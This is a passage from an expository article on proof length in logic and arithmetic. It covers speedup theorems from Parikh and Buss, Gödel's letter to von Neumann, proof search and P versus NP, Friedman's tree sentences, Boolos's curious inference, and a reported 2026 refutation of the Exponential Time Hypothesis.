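Parikh proved the first case of Gödel's claim for lines in 1973, for second-order arithmetic over PA. His main step was to show that if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on all have PA proofs of at most k lines, for one fixed k, then PA proves "A(x) for every x". Let A(n) be the sentence that no PA proof of size n or less ends in a contradiction. Second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA), and each A(n) follows by substituting n, so the same number of lines is enough for every n. If PA could also prove every A(n) within some fixed number of lines, it would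 prove "A(x) for every x", which is Con(PA). But PA does not prove Con(PA) if it is consistent.

To prove the theorem about PA, Parikh worked with proof skeletons, which record the rule behind each line and the earlier lines it uses but leave out the formulas. Only finitely many skeletons have k lines or fewer, although infinitely many proofs do. One then has to find formulas that fit a skeleton. Parikh used a version of PA in which addition and multiplication are relations, such as "x plus y is z", so that successor is the only function symbol. Every term is then some number of successor symbols in front of 0 or a variable. Finding terms that fit amounts to solving equations that involve only addition, which can be done with the decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic. With + and × as function symbols, terms can branch, and no algorithm solves the general problem of finding terms that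 fit.

Parikh and Krajíček extended the result to all orders, but still without the usual function symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for arithmetic in its usual form, with + and × as function symbols. The proof also covers languages with more function symbols and systems that accept every logical tautology as an axiom. Burel, in *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*, states the theorem in full. For every order i, arithmetic of order i proves infinitely many sentences about whole numbers for which no fixed number of lines is always enough, while in arithmetic of order i + 1 the same fixed number of lines is enough for every one of them.

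This is stronger than Gödel's claim, which covers only computable functions. If any function f bounded the speedup, computable or not, then its largest value up to k would be a fixed number of lines that is enough to prove every sentence in the family in the weaker theory. The result does not hold when length is counted in symbols, because only finitely many sentences have proofs of n symbols or fewer in the stronger theory. For each n, some number of symbols is therefore enough to prove all of those sentences that the weaker theory also proves. That number, as a function of n, bounds the speedup, even if no program can compute it.

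Buss proved his theorem using no-counterexample statements that refer to the length of their own proofs, much like S(N) but counting lines instead of symbols. Finite consistency statements do not seem to work for this theorem. A second proof in the same paper uses an idea of Richard Statman's to avoid self-reference. Pudlak reports that Statman and Buss also proved a counterpart of the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem for proof length measured in lines. If a schematic theory leaves σ undecided, then there is an infinite set of its theorems that can all be proved within some fixed number of lines once σ is added, but not within any fixed number of lines in the original theory.

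Burel shows that the speedup also depends on what counts as a step. In the systems Burel studies, routine calculations such as 2 + 2 = 4 do not count as steps, as long as a computer can check them in polynomial time. One can then translate higher-order proofs into first-order arithmetic with suitable calculation rules, and the number of steps grows at most linearly. Burel concludes that the speedup in Buss's theorem comes at least partly from simple computations.

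### Searching with a new axiom

A bounded reasoner who searches PA for a proof of S(10¹⁰⁰) will never finish, although a proof exists. The same reasoner could write out a proof after adding Con(PA) to the axioms. So a failed search in one theory is weak evidence that a search in another would fail, even when both theories prove the sentence.

Pudlak makes a similar point about P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some problems one can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Even if someone proved that every proof of the conjecture in ZF is too long to write down, we might still not know why nobody has found a proof, because there might be a short one in ZF plus Con(ZF). Pudlak takes this as a reason to study weak theories too, and to find out which are adequate for which problems.

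Finding a proof of φ in the stronger theory, T plus σ, can also leave open whether T alone proves φ. Such a proof shows that T proves "σ implies φ", but φ itself may have a much longer proof in T or none at all. For S(N) we know the answer from a separate argument, but no program can list all the sentences that T cannot prove.

The reasoner must also trust the new axiom, and the speedup it gives is no evidence that the axiom is true. The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski holds for every unprovable σ, including false ones. In the extreme case, adding 0 = 1 to PA gives every sentence a proof not much longer than itself, but these proofs are no evidence that the sentences are true.

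How much trust the reasoner needs depends on the kind of sentence φ is. If φ is a no-counterexample statement, the reasoner only needs to trust that PA plus σ is consistent. PA refutes every false no-counterexample statement, so PA plus σ would be inconsistent if it proved one. Even the false axiom "PA contains a contradiction" is safe for proving no-counterexample statements, because if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when the axiom is added. However, the new theory is unreliable about search statements, since the added axiom is itself a false search statement.

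Someone who already relies on PA's theorems needs little additional trust to accept Con(PA), but accepting stronger axioms can require much more. Fuchino (2018), in *Mathematics and Set Theory*, notes that since 1931 many mathematicians have tried to work in the weakest theories possible to be safe. Fuchino sees the speedup theorem as a reason to study mathematics in very strong theories, including ZFC with axioms that assert the existence of extremely large infinite sets. If one of those axioms turned out to contradict ZFC, the short proofs that depend on it would no longer support their conclusions.

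## From 1956: Searching for proofs up to a given length

A searcher has no computable rule for when to conclude that a sentence has no proof at all. But the searcher can fix a length limit k and ask only whether there is a proof of at most k symbols. A computer can always answer that by checking every string of up to k symbols, so the question becomes how long the computer takes. If the answer is no, a longer proof may still exist, but this may hardly matter in practice if k is so large that nobody could write out a longer proof.

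The limit on proof length has to count symbols rather than lines. Buss (1991), in *The undecidability of k-provability*, proved that no algorithm decides whether a sentence has a proof of at most k lines in the sequent calculus, a standard set of rules for first-order logic. For any set of numbers that a computer can list, there are a formula and a fixed k such that the formula, applied to a number, has a proof of at most k lines exactly when the number is in the set. If the set consists of the code numbers of programs that halt, an algorithm that decided whether such proofs exist would solve the halting problem.

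### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that decides, for any formula of first-order logic and any k, whether the formula has a proof of k symbols. He asked how fast the number of steps must grow with k for the best possible machine and the hardest formulas. In the translation that Buss quotes, Gödel states that the number grows at least in proportion to k. He thought that if some machine needed only about c × k steps for a constant c, or even c × k², the consequences would be "of the greatest importance". Mathematicians could then choose k so large that if the machine found no proof, it would make no sense to think about the problem any further. A machine could do all their thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms.

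Gödel considered such a machine entirely possible. The proof that the decision problem is unsolvable seemed to yield no lower bound on its running time better than a multiple of k. He also knew of other finite problems that can be solved in about log N steps instead of by trying N candidates, such as determining whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by a given prime. He asked whether primality testing was another. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a primality test whose running time is at most a polynomial in the number of digits.

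With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are about 1.1 × 10ᵏ strings of up to k symbols. The table compares a computer that checks a billion strings a second with one that needs only k² steps and performs a billion steps a second.

| Length limit k | Checking every string | A method with k² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 seconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| 15 | 13 days | 0.2 microseconds |
| 20 | 3,500 years | 0.4 microseconds |
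| 30 | 35 trillion years | 0.9 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10⁹⁸³ years | 1 millisecond |

In a year, the first computer can check all strings of up to 16 symbols. A computer ten times as fast can check those of up to 17 symbols, and one a thousand times as fast those of up to 19. Discarding strings that could not be part of a proof helps, but even if only two choices remained at each symbol, a tenfold increase in speed would add just three or four symbols. With the k² method, the same increase would roughly triple the length limit.

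### P, NP and the cost of proof search

Complexity theorists now state Gödel's question in terms of two classes of yes-or-no problems. *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in *polynomial time*, meaning in at most a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n¹⁰, where n is the length of the input. *NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

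The search for a proof of at most k symbols is in NP if the input counts as at least k symbols long, because the proof is the certificate. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that one can rewrite any problem in NP as a case of it in polynomial time. This holds even for propositional logic, whose formulas combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A polynomial-time algorithm for the problem therefore exists if and only if P = NP.

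If a machine as fast as the one Gödel imagined could exist, then P = NP. But P = NP would not guarantee such a machine, because the best algorithm might need k¹⁰ steps. For k = 1,000, that is 10³⁰ steps, or about 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm is slow on some formulas, but those might not be the ones that interest mathematicians.

Buss uses the experience of mathematicians to argue against Gödel's optimism. He says that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult, even for people and machines working together, and that part of the difficulty is deciding whether a sentence has a proof of moderate length. He concludes that no machine can reliably answer such questions in c × k or c × k² steps, unless c is very large. The argument depends on its first premise, which generalises from the difficulty mathematicians have had so far.

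The proven lower bound is much weaker. Gödel stated it without proof, and Buss later proved it. Suppose a machine M always decided the question in fewer than δk steps, for some small δ. Buss constructs a formula F that states, in effect, that M does not accept F within δk steps. If M accepted F, then F would be false but have a proof, which is impossible because the rules of logic do not prove falsehoods. So M does not accept F, and F is true. But writing out M's run then gives a proof of F, and if this proof has at most k symbols, M should have accepted F.

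Describing the run in so few symbols is hard, since copying out the tape at every step would take far too many. Buss divides the tapes into blocks of about log k cells and the run into short stretches, so that each of the machine's heads stays within two neighbouring blocks during a stretch. The proof then records the situation only at the end of each stretch.

Buss also proved a conjecture of Stephen Cook's about *nondeterministic* machines, which may have several permitted moves at a step and accept if any sequence of moves leads to acceptance. Such a machine can in effect guess a proof and then check it, but it still cannot decide the question in time that grows more slowly than k/log k. *SAT* is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a propositional formula true. According to *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026),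 nobody has proved a lower bound that grows faster than linearly for SAT, or for many other standard NP-complete problems, on general-purpose deterministic machines with unrestricted memory. Seventy years after Gödel's letter, the time these problems require could still be almost anywhere between linear and exponential.

A searcher who finds no proof of at most k symbols also faces the problem of convincing others without making them repeat the search. There is no obvious short certificate for a "no" answer, as a proof is for "yes". The class *coNP* contains the problems whose "no" answers have the kind of certificate that NP requires for "yes". Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, then under any system of certificates, some sentences have no proof of at most k symbols and no certificate of polynomial length showing this.

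### Finite consistency statements

For the sentence 0 = 1, however, short certificates exist. The *finite consistency statement* Con_T(n) is the sentence that no proof in the theory T with n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction. A consistent T can prove Con_T(n) by checking every string of up to n symbols, but that proof is exponentially long. Pudlák (1986), in *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements*, showed that the usual theories of arithmetic have proofs of at most nᶜ symbols for some fixed c, and the following year he reduced this bound to a fixed multiple of n.

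Pudlák's proofs use definitions of truth for short formulas. Alfred Tarski proved that T cannot define truth for all sentences in its own language. But for any particular n, T can define truth for formulas of up to n symbols, using a definition not much longer than n. T can then prove that all axioms of up to that length are true, that the rules lead only from truths to truths, and that 0 = 1 is not true. Since a proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols, no such proof ends in 0 = 1.

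The proofs cannot be much shorter than this. Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pudlák in 1986 showed that for some ε > 0, T has no proof of Con_T(n) with nᵋ or fewer symbols. Pudlák later raised this lower bound to a constant multiple of n/(log n)² for a suitable choice of proof rules.

The argument uses the sentence S(N) from Gödel's speedup theorem, which is equivalent to the statement that S(N) has no proof in T with fewer than N symbols. If S(N) were false, it would have such a proof, and T would then prove a contradiction in at most Nᶜ symbols, for some fixed c. T can carry out this reasoning briefly, so it has a short proof that Con_T(Nᶜ) implies S(N). Since every proof of S(N) has at least N symbols, a proof of Con_T(Nᶜ) can't be much shorter than N symbols. The same implication, combined with Pudlák's short proofs of finite consistency, also gives a proof of S(N) of polynomial length, which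 is a better upper bound.

T therefore has a fairly short proof of Con_T(n) for every n, but these cannot be combined into a proof of Con(T), the statement that Con_T(n) holds for all n. Each proof uses its own definition of truth, and these definitions cover longer formulas as n grows. A single proof of this kind for all n would need a definition that covers every formula, and T has none. The second incompleteness theorem rules out any other proof of Con(T) in T. T can prove that each Con_T(n) has a proof in T, but it cannot prove from this that they are all true. The short proofs also give no independent evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T would prove all the finite consistency statements too, including the false ones.

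### How much stronger theories help

Let T⁺ be T plus the axiom Con(T). T⁺ can prove Con_T(n) by substituting n into Con(T), so the proof is barely longer than the numeral for n. It is less clear how hard it is for T to prove Con_T⁺(n). By Pudlák's upper bound, T⁺ proves Con_T⁺(n) in a number of symbols at most polynomial in n. Pudlák conjectured that T cannot do the same. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, states the conjecture as the claim that for every constant c, there are arbitrarily large n for which T needs more than nᶜ symbols to prove Con_T⁺(n).

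Monroe says that T *simulates* a theory U if T proves the statements Con_U(n) in a number of symbols at most polynomial in n. T can sometimes simulate the theory formed by adding an axiom that T cannot prove. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov showed that PA simulates PA plus a "slow" consistency statement, a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove. Monroe had proposed that T simulates T plus a true axiom exactly when elementary arithmetic proves that, if T is consistent, it remains consistent with the axiom added. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample, so there is still no general criterion.

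Monroe's main result implies that if T fails to simulate T plus some true axiom, then for every sufficiently large k, T also fails to simulate a weak base theory plus the exact value of the busy beaver function BB(k). To see why, let U be T plus the true axiom, and choose k large enough for a k-state machine to search U for a contradiction. Given the value of BB(k), the base theory can prove by a finite calculation that this machine never halts, and so prove Con(U). If T had short finite consistency proofs for the base theory plus the value of BB(k), it would therefore also have them for U.

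It is an open problem whether every sound theory of the kind Monroe considers fails to simulate some true extension of itself. Monroe's theorem does not establish that any such failure occurs. If they all do fail, then NP ≠ coNP. The problem is equivalent to one about propositional logic.

### Propositional proofs that are hard to find

A propositional formula is a *tautology* if it is true for every assignment of true and false to its variables. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a *propositional proof system* as any method of proof that a computer can check in polynomial time and that proves all tautologies and nothing else. Truth tables are one example, but the table for a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (Akbar Tabatabai, 2025) explains that some proof system has proofs of polynomial length for all tautologies if and only if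 NP = coNP. Akbar Tabatabai calls the expected absence of such a system the propositional analogue of incompleteness. Every tautology has a proof in every proof system, but it may not have a short one.

A proof system is *optimal* if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Monroe combines the busy beaver theorem with older work by Jan Krajíček and Pudlák to prove that no optimal system exists if and only if every sound theory fails to simulate the base theory plus the value of BB(k), for all sufficiently large k.

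Even where a short proof exists, it may be hard to find. A proof system is *automatable* if some algorithm finds a proof in time polynomial in s whenever there is a proof of size s. *Resolution* is a proof system for showing that a set of clauses cannot all be true. Its rule derives "A or B" from "p or A" and "not-p or B", and is applied repeatedly until it yields a contradiction. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP.

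*The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea. To find out whether some assignment makes a formula φ true, one writes a second formula R, which states that φ has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If an assignment makes φ true, φ has no refutation, so R is false, and the assignment yields a short refutation of R. If no assignment makes φ true, every refutation of R is exponentially long. An algorithm that quickly found short refutations would find one in the first case and run past its time limit in the second, so it would solve SAT in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time search for resolution proofs will therefore sometimes fail even though a short proof exists.

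For stronger proof systems the evidence is less direct. According to Akbar Tabatabai, the full propositional sequent calculus is not automatable unless small circuits can break Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a widely used method for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel. The *constant-depth Frege* systems lie between resolution and that calculus. They resemble textbook logic but limit how deeply formulas may nest "and" and "or". Nobody knows whether automating them is NP-hard for formulas made of clauses, and Arteche and colleagues prove that one natural approach will not settle it. These systems have fairly short proofs that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short resolution refutation, so a short refutation of R no longer shows that φ is satisfiable. Even given such a refutation, deciding whether φ is satisfiable is NP-hard, if rewriting one problem as another may take slightly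 more than polynomial time.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results for proof search assumed more than P ≠ NP. *3-SAT* is SAT for formulas whose clauses each have at most three variables or negated variables, such as "p or not-q or r". With n variables, trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that for some ε > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps, which is called the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had long publicly doubted it.

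AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis, but it does so very slowly. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean verified a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough for the refutation. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

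Results about proof search that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support. In 2019, for example, Ian Mertz, Toniann Pitassi and Yuanhao Wei used the hypothesis to show that resolution is not automatable even in slightly more than polynomial time. The theorem of Atserias and Müller, which assumes only that P ≠ NP, is unaffected, as are the results based on cryptography.

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990 and that the new algorithms do not contradict. The assumption is that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT for formulas made of clauses in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where L is the length of the formula. Many lower bounds still hold under this assumption with a slightly smaller exponent, but it cannot support results that depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent.

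The new algorithm would speed up proof search only if rewriting the problem as 3-SAT does not make it much larger. The best general method turns a nondeterministic run of t steps into a formula with about t log t variables. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) point out in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that even the sharpest form of the new bound then gives about 2^(t√log t) steps, more than the roughly 2ᵗ needed to try every sequence of choices. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems of finding a connected part of a network. A natural way to express connectedness gives each of the n points a pointer to another point, which takes about n log n variables in all.

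Strassle and Subercaseaux avoid the extra factor by cutting the run into short segments and encoding each one separately. They write a separate constraint problem, with only about t variables, for every pattern in which the machine's heads could move between blocks of tape. A stronger version of the new algorithm solves these problems, and the whole simulation takes 2^(O(t/√log t)) steps.

For proof search, t is the time a nondeterministic machine needs to guess and check a proof of k symbols. If t is proportional to k, the exponent in the time bound falls from a multiple of k, as in exhaustive search, to a multiple of k/√log k. If checking takes k log k steps, the exponent is about k√log k, so exhaustive search has the better bound.

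Even in the favourable case, the gain is theoretical. With logarithms to base 2, √log k is about 4.5 when k is a million, and constant factors can easily outweigh that. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that for general 3-SAT, no algorithm of this type beats the best older methods on instances with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with about 1,800 digits.

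## From 1971: Theorems with enormous proofs in one system and short proofs in another

The sentences S(N) that Parikh described in 1971 have only enormous proofs in PA, but they refer to their own proofs, and few mathematicians would ever need to prove one. Since the early 1980s, the logician Harvey Friedman has found sentences about finite trees that also have only enormous proofs in PA. These sentences do not refer to proofs, and they have short proofs in second-order arithmetic.

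### Friedman's finite trees

A *tree* here has one vertex as its root, every other vertex has exactly one parent, and each vertex has a label from a fixed list. A tree S *embeds* in a tree T if we can match each vertex of S with a different vertex of T so that labels agree and the nearest common ancestor of any two vertices of S is matched with the nearest common ancestor of their partners in T. If all labels are the same, a root with two children embeds in every tree that branches somewhere, but not in an unbranched chain, however long.

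Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that every infinite sequence of finite trees with labels from a finite list contains a tree that embeds in a later one. *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) explains that PA cannot directly express this theorem because the theorem concerns all infinite sequences. Friedman's versions concern finite sequences and limit the size of the trees. In one version, the ith tree has at most i vertices. Such a sequence is called *bad* if no tree in it embeds in a later one.

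With one label, a bad sequence has only one tree, because a lone vertex embeds in every tree. With two labels, the longest bad sequence has three trees. It can start with a lone vertex labelled 1, which prevents later trees from using that label. The second tree can then be two connected vertices labelled 2, and the third a lone vertex labelled 2, after which no tree can follow. (Friedman (2006), in *Sigma01/optimal*, gives the maximum as two, but this sequence has three trees.) With three labels, the longest bad sequence is still finite, but its length exceeds any tower of exponentials anyone could write out.

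Friedman first studied the case of six labels. The six-label sentence is "For some n, no sequence of n trees is bad." It is a search statement, because a program can go through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, list the finitely many sequences of n trees that respect the size limits, and halt at the first n for which none is bad. The sentence is true, so PA proves it.

However, any proof in PA is enormous. In *a very exciting claim 1*, Friedman (2006) gives a lower bound of 2^[1000] symbols, a tower of 1,000 twos, 2^(2^(2^…)). The bound applies to a far stronger theory of numbers and sets that contains PA. R. L. Smith published the original proof in 1985, and Friedman later sketched an argument that three labels suffice for the same bound. PA also needs at least 2^[1000] symbols for a version without labels, where the ith tree may have up to i + 10 vertices.

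The lower bound relies on the fact that a short proof of a search statement limits how long the search can take. In *Clarification of Smith Article*, Friedman (2006) supposes that the strong theory has a proof of the six-label sentence with a code number x no larger than 2^[1006]. Analyzing the theory then yields a number p such that the search must succeed by n = p, and a sequence of p trees, using only the labels 1 and 2, in which no tree embeds in a later one. These trees are too big to start a sequence, since the ith may have 2^(1000x) + i vertices.

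But four labels are left over, and Friedman uses them to build an opening sequence of 2^[1008] trees. Each opening tree contains a label that the p later trees lack, so it can't embed in any of them. After that many trees, the size limit is high enough for the p later trees to follow. The combined sequence is bad and has more than p trees, but the search was supposed to show that no sequence of p trees is bad, so no such proof exists.

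The bound hardly depends on how one writes proofs. Friedman (1998), in *length of proofs*, says that allowing different abbreviations might lower the tower from 1,000 twos to about 998. The target of the search, the number n, is even larger, and in *Big numbers* (2006), Friedman corrects readers who had confused it with the bound on proof length.

For PA itself, the true proof length is far above 2^[1000]. In a later post also titled *Clarification of Smith Article* (2006), Friedman considers the three-label sentence in a theory that contains PA but is weaker than the one above. If the stronger theory can prove in at most 2^[1000] symbols that a Turing machine halts, then every proof of the sentence in the weaker theory has more symbols than that machine's running time.

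### The short proof of the tree sentences

In second-order arithmetic, a set of numbers can code an infinite sequence of trees, so Kruskal's theorem can be stated and proved there. Gallier (1991), in *What's So Special About Kruskal's Theorem and the Ordinal Γ0?*, presents a proof based on an idea of Crispin Nash-Williams. We suppose there is an infinite sequence in which no tree embeds in a later one. We choose a smallest tree T₁ that can begin such a sequence, then a smallest T₂ that can follow T₁ in one, and so on. Cutting off the roots then splits each tree into branches.

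If some infinite sequence of these branches had no branch embedding in a later one, we could splice it onto the beginning of the chosen sequence and get a counterexample with a smaller tree at some position. The choice of smallest trees rules this out. A theorem by Graham Higman extends the conclusion from single branches to finite lists of branches. So among the infinitely many chosen trees that share a root label, there are two where each branch of the earlier tree embeds in a different branch of the later one. The earlier tree therefore embeds in the later one, which contradicts the assumption.

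The six-label sentence follows from Kruskal's theorem. If there were bad sequences of every finite length using six labels, we could build an infinite one tree by tree, since each position allows only finitely many trees. Kruskal's theorem rules out an infinite bad sequence, so for some n there is no bad sequence of n trees. Friedman estimates that the corresponding proof for three labels takes at most about a trillion symbols in a part of second-order arithmetic, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk. This argument cannot be carried out in PA because the choice of T₁ refers to all infinite counterexamples at once.

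PA cannot prove a more general version at all, in which the trees have no labels and the ith tree can have up to i + k vertices. Friedman proved that for every k there is a limit on the length of bad sequences, and that even a theory much stronger than PA cannot prove this. *A modified sentence unprovable in PA* (2014) reports the same result for a slightly different size limit. For each particular k, the claim is a search statement that PA proves, but PA cannot prove that the claim holds for every k.

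### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos published an example in 1987, in "A Curious Inference", that uses only logic and no axioms of arithmetic. Its premises describe a function f, a function s that one can read as "the next number", and a property D:

- f(n, 1) = s(1)
- f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
- D(1)
- if D(x), then D(s(x))

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 abbreviates s(s(s(s(1)))). For whole numbers, the equations make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) a tower of x twos. They make f(4, 3) equal to 65,536 and f(4, 4) a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

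The obvious derivation starts from D(1) and applies the last premise until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos showed that every derivation in first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols, where f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. But a derivation in second-order logic fits on a few pages.

In second-order logic we can speak of all properties at once. Let N be the collection of things that have every property that holds of 1 and passes from each x to s(x). Then 1 is in N, and if x is in N, so is s(x). By induction on x, the second premise shows that f(1, x) is in N for every x in N. If f(n, x) is in N for every x in N, the third premise shows that the same is true of f(s(n), x). So f(n, x) is in N for all n and x in N, and in particular f(5, 5) is in N. Since D is one of these properties, f(5, 5) has it, and we have shown this without calculating f(5, 5).

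### Paris–Harrington and the strength of induction

Large differences also appear between PA and its fragments. In 1977, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington proved that PA cannot prove a true statement about colourings, the Paris–Harrington principle. Suppose each n-element subset of {0, …, N − 1} has one of k colours. The principle is that, for all k, m and n, some N is large enough to guarantee a set of at least m of these numbers whose n-element subsets all have the same colour and whose size is at least as large as its smallest member. For fixed k, m and n, this is a search statement that even very weak theories prove.

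Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, asks how much induction a reasonable proof needs. Freund considers theories weaker than PA that allow induction only for properties that begin with "there is a number" and have at most j alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all". For instances about subsets of size n, induction with j = n − 1 gives short and natural proofs. Freund proves that with j = n − 2 and a number of colours that depends on n, every proof has a code number of at least F(n − 3) once n is large enough. The function F eventually outgrows every function that PA can prove to have a value for every input. Measuring length in symbols instead of by code number makes little difference, because the logarithm of F also outgrows all those functions.

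Freund also takes this as evidence about whether natural proofs exist. A single proof idea that works for every n should come with a recipe for writing out the nth proof, and elementary reasoning should be enough to show that the recipe works. No such recipe can produce proofs that grow as fast as F. But Freund concedes that "large enough" might mean numbers so huge that the theorem has no practical significance.

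Friedman proved a related result that gives a specific lower bound on proof length. Let n(k) be the length of the longest sequence x₁, x₂, … over a k-letter alphabet in which no block xᵢ … x₂ᵢ is a subsequence of a later block xₘ … x₂ₘ. Then n(1) = 3 and n(2) = 11. A proof that n(4) exists takes at least 2^[1000] symbols with the j = 1 form of induction, but there is a short proof with j = 2. PA contains both forms, so it also has a short proof.

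### What it costs to translate a proof

These examples compare particular theorems in two systems. Other results measure how much longer proofs can become, in the worst case, when one translates them from one system into another:

| System with longer proofs | System with shorter proofs | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic without lemmas | First-order logic with lemmas | More than any fixed number of exponentials |
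| Resolution | Textbook propositional logic | Exponential |
| First-order logic | Second-order logic | For Boolos's inference, from a few pages to at least a tower of 65,536 twos |
| PA | Second-order arithmetic | More than any computable function |
| PA | ACA₀ (PA with sets that arithmetic can define) | A tower of exponentials |
| Presburger arithmetic with remainder axioms | Presburger arithmetic with induction | At least double and at most triple exponential |
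| Real closed fields with root axioms | Real closed fields with least upper bounds | At least double exponential |

The first row concerns the *cut rule*, which lets a proof establish a lemma once and use it repeatedly. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that x + 1 has it whenever x does. Without lemmas, it takes 1,048,576 steps to show that 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 has the property. With lemmas, we can use the assumption twice to show that x + 2 has the property whenever x does, then use that result twice to show the same for x + 4. After 20 such lemmas, we reach x + 2²⁰. Lemmas with a more complicated logical structure save far more steps.

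Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that every theorem of first-order logic can be proved without the cut rule, which lets proofs use lemmas. Proofs without cut contain only formulas made from parts of the theorem, so a search program has fewer formulas to try. But Pudlak points out that the shortest such proof can be much longer than the shortest proof with cut. Even with lemmas, the first-order proof in Boolos's example would be enormous, because f(5, 5) is so large that shortening the proof by a tower of exponentials would not be enough.

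Resolution has a similar weakness. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that it needs exponentially long proofs of the *pigeonhole principle*, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes. Buss showed two years later that textbook propositional systems have polynomial-length proofs of it. Pudlak considers such lower bounds very important for designers of theorem-proving programs. If a resolution program has run for years without proving a formula of this kind, that gives little reason to doubt that a short proof exists in another system.

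Two sets of axioms can also have exactly the same consequences and still differ greatly in proof length. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition, can be axiomatized with induction, or by replacing induction with a separate axiom for each prime p, which states that every number leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1 when divided by p. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) compares proof lengths in the two systems for the statement that every number can be divided with remainder by every positive number up to 2^(2ⁿ).

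The theory has no multiplication sign, but a formula of length polynomial in n can define multiplication by numbers up to that limit. Each stage of the definition breaks the multiplier into a product of two smaller numbers plus a smaller remainder, and uses the previous stage to multiply by those. With induction, the statement then has a short proof. If x is a multiple of y plus a remainder, then so is x + 1, because we can either increase the remainder by one or, if it was already y − 1, set it to zero and move to the next multiple of y.

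Without induction, a proof needs the axiom for some prime larger than 2^(2ⁿ − 1). Pakhomov and Daoud prove this by building a structure in which all the axioms for smaller primes hold but the statement is false. The axiom for p contains a written-out sum of p terms, so it is longer than p symbols. The axiom needed for n = 5 therefore has more than two billion symbols, and the one for n = 8 has more than 5 × 10⁷⁶.

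Their result for real closed fields, the theory of addition and multiplication of real numbers, uses the same idea. One axiomatization includes axioms that every bounded, non-empty set definable in its language has a least upper bound. The other instead has an axiom that positive numbers have square roots and, for each odd degree, an axiom that polynomials of that degree have roots. The least-upper-bound axioms give short proofs that 2 has roots of very high order.

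In both theories, an algorithm can decide whether a statement is a theorem, so we can compute when to stop searching for a proof from either set of axioms. But a search long enough with one set can be far too short with the other.

### When translation is cheap

Translating a proof from one system to another lengthens it by at most a polynomial factor when each rule and axiom of the first has a short derivation in the second. This holds for the usual textbook systems of first-order logic with the cut rule, so a searcher's choice among them makes little difference. It also holds for two finite lists of axioms with the same consequences, because we can derive each axiom once and attach the derivations to any proof. With infinitely many axioms, these derivations can grow. For example, short instances of induction in Presburger arithmetic correspond to enormous combinations of remainder axioms.

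Adding a principle to a system can shorten proofs of a certain kind of sentence even when it doesn't let the system prove any new sentences of that kind. ACA₀ proves the same sentences about numbers as PA, but Pudlák showed that some of them have proofs in ACA₀ that are shorter than any proof in PA by a tower of exponentials. He found the same difference between ZF and a set theory that adds classes to it.

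Other additions barely shorten proofs. By Ramsey's theorem for pairs, if we colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, some infinite set has all its pairs in one colour. A colouring is *stable* if, for each number, its pairs with all sufficiently large numbers have the same colour. The theorem splits into a cohesive part, that every colouring is stable on some infinite set, and a stable part, that every stable colouring has an infinite one-coloured set.

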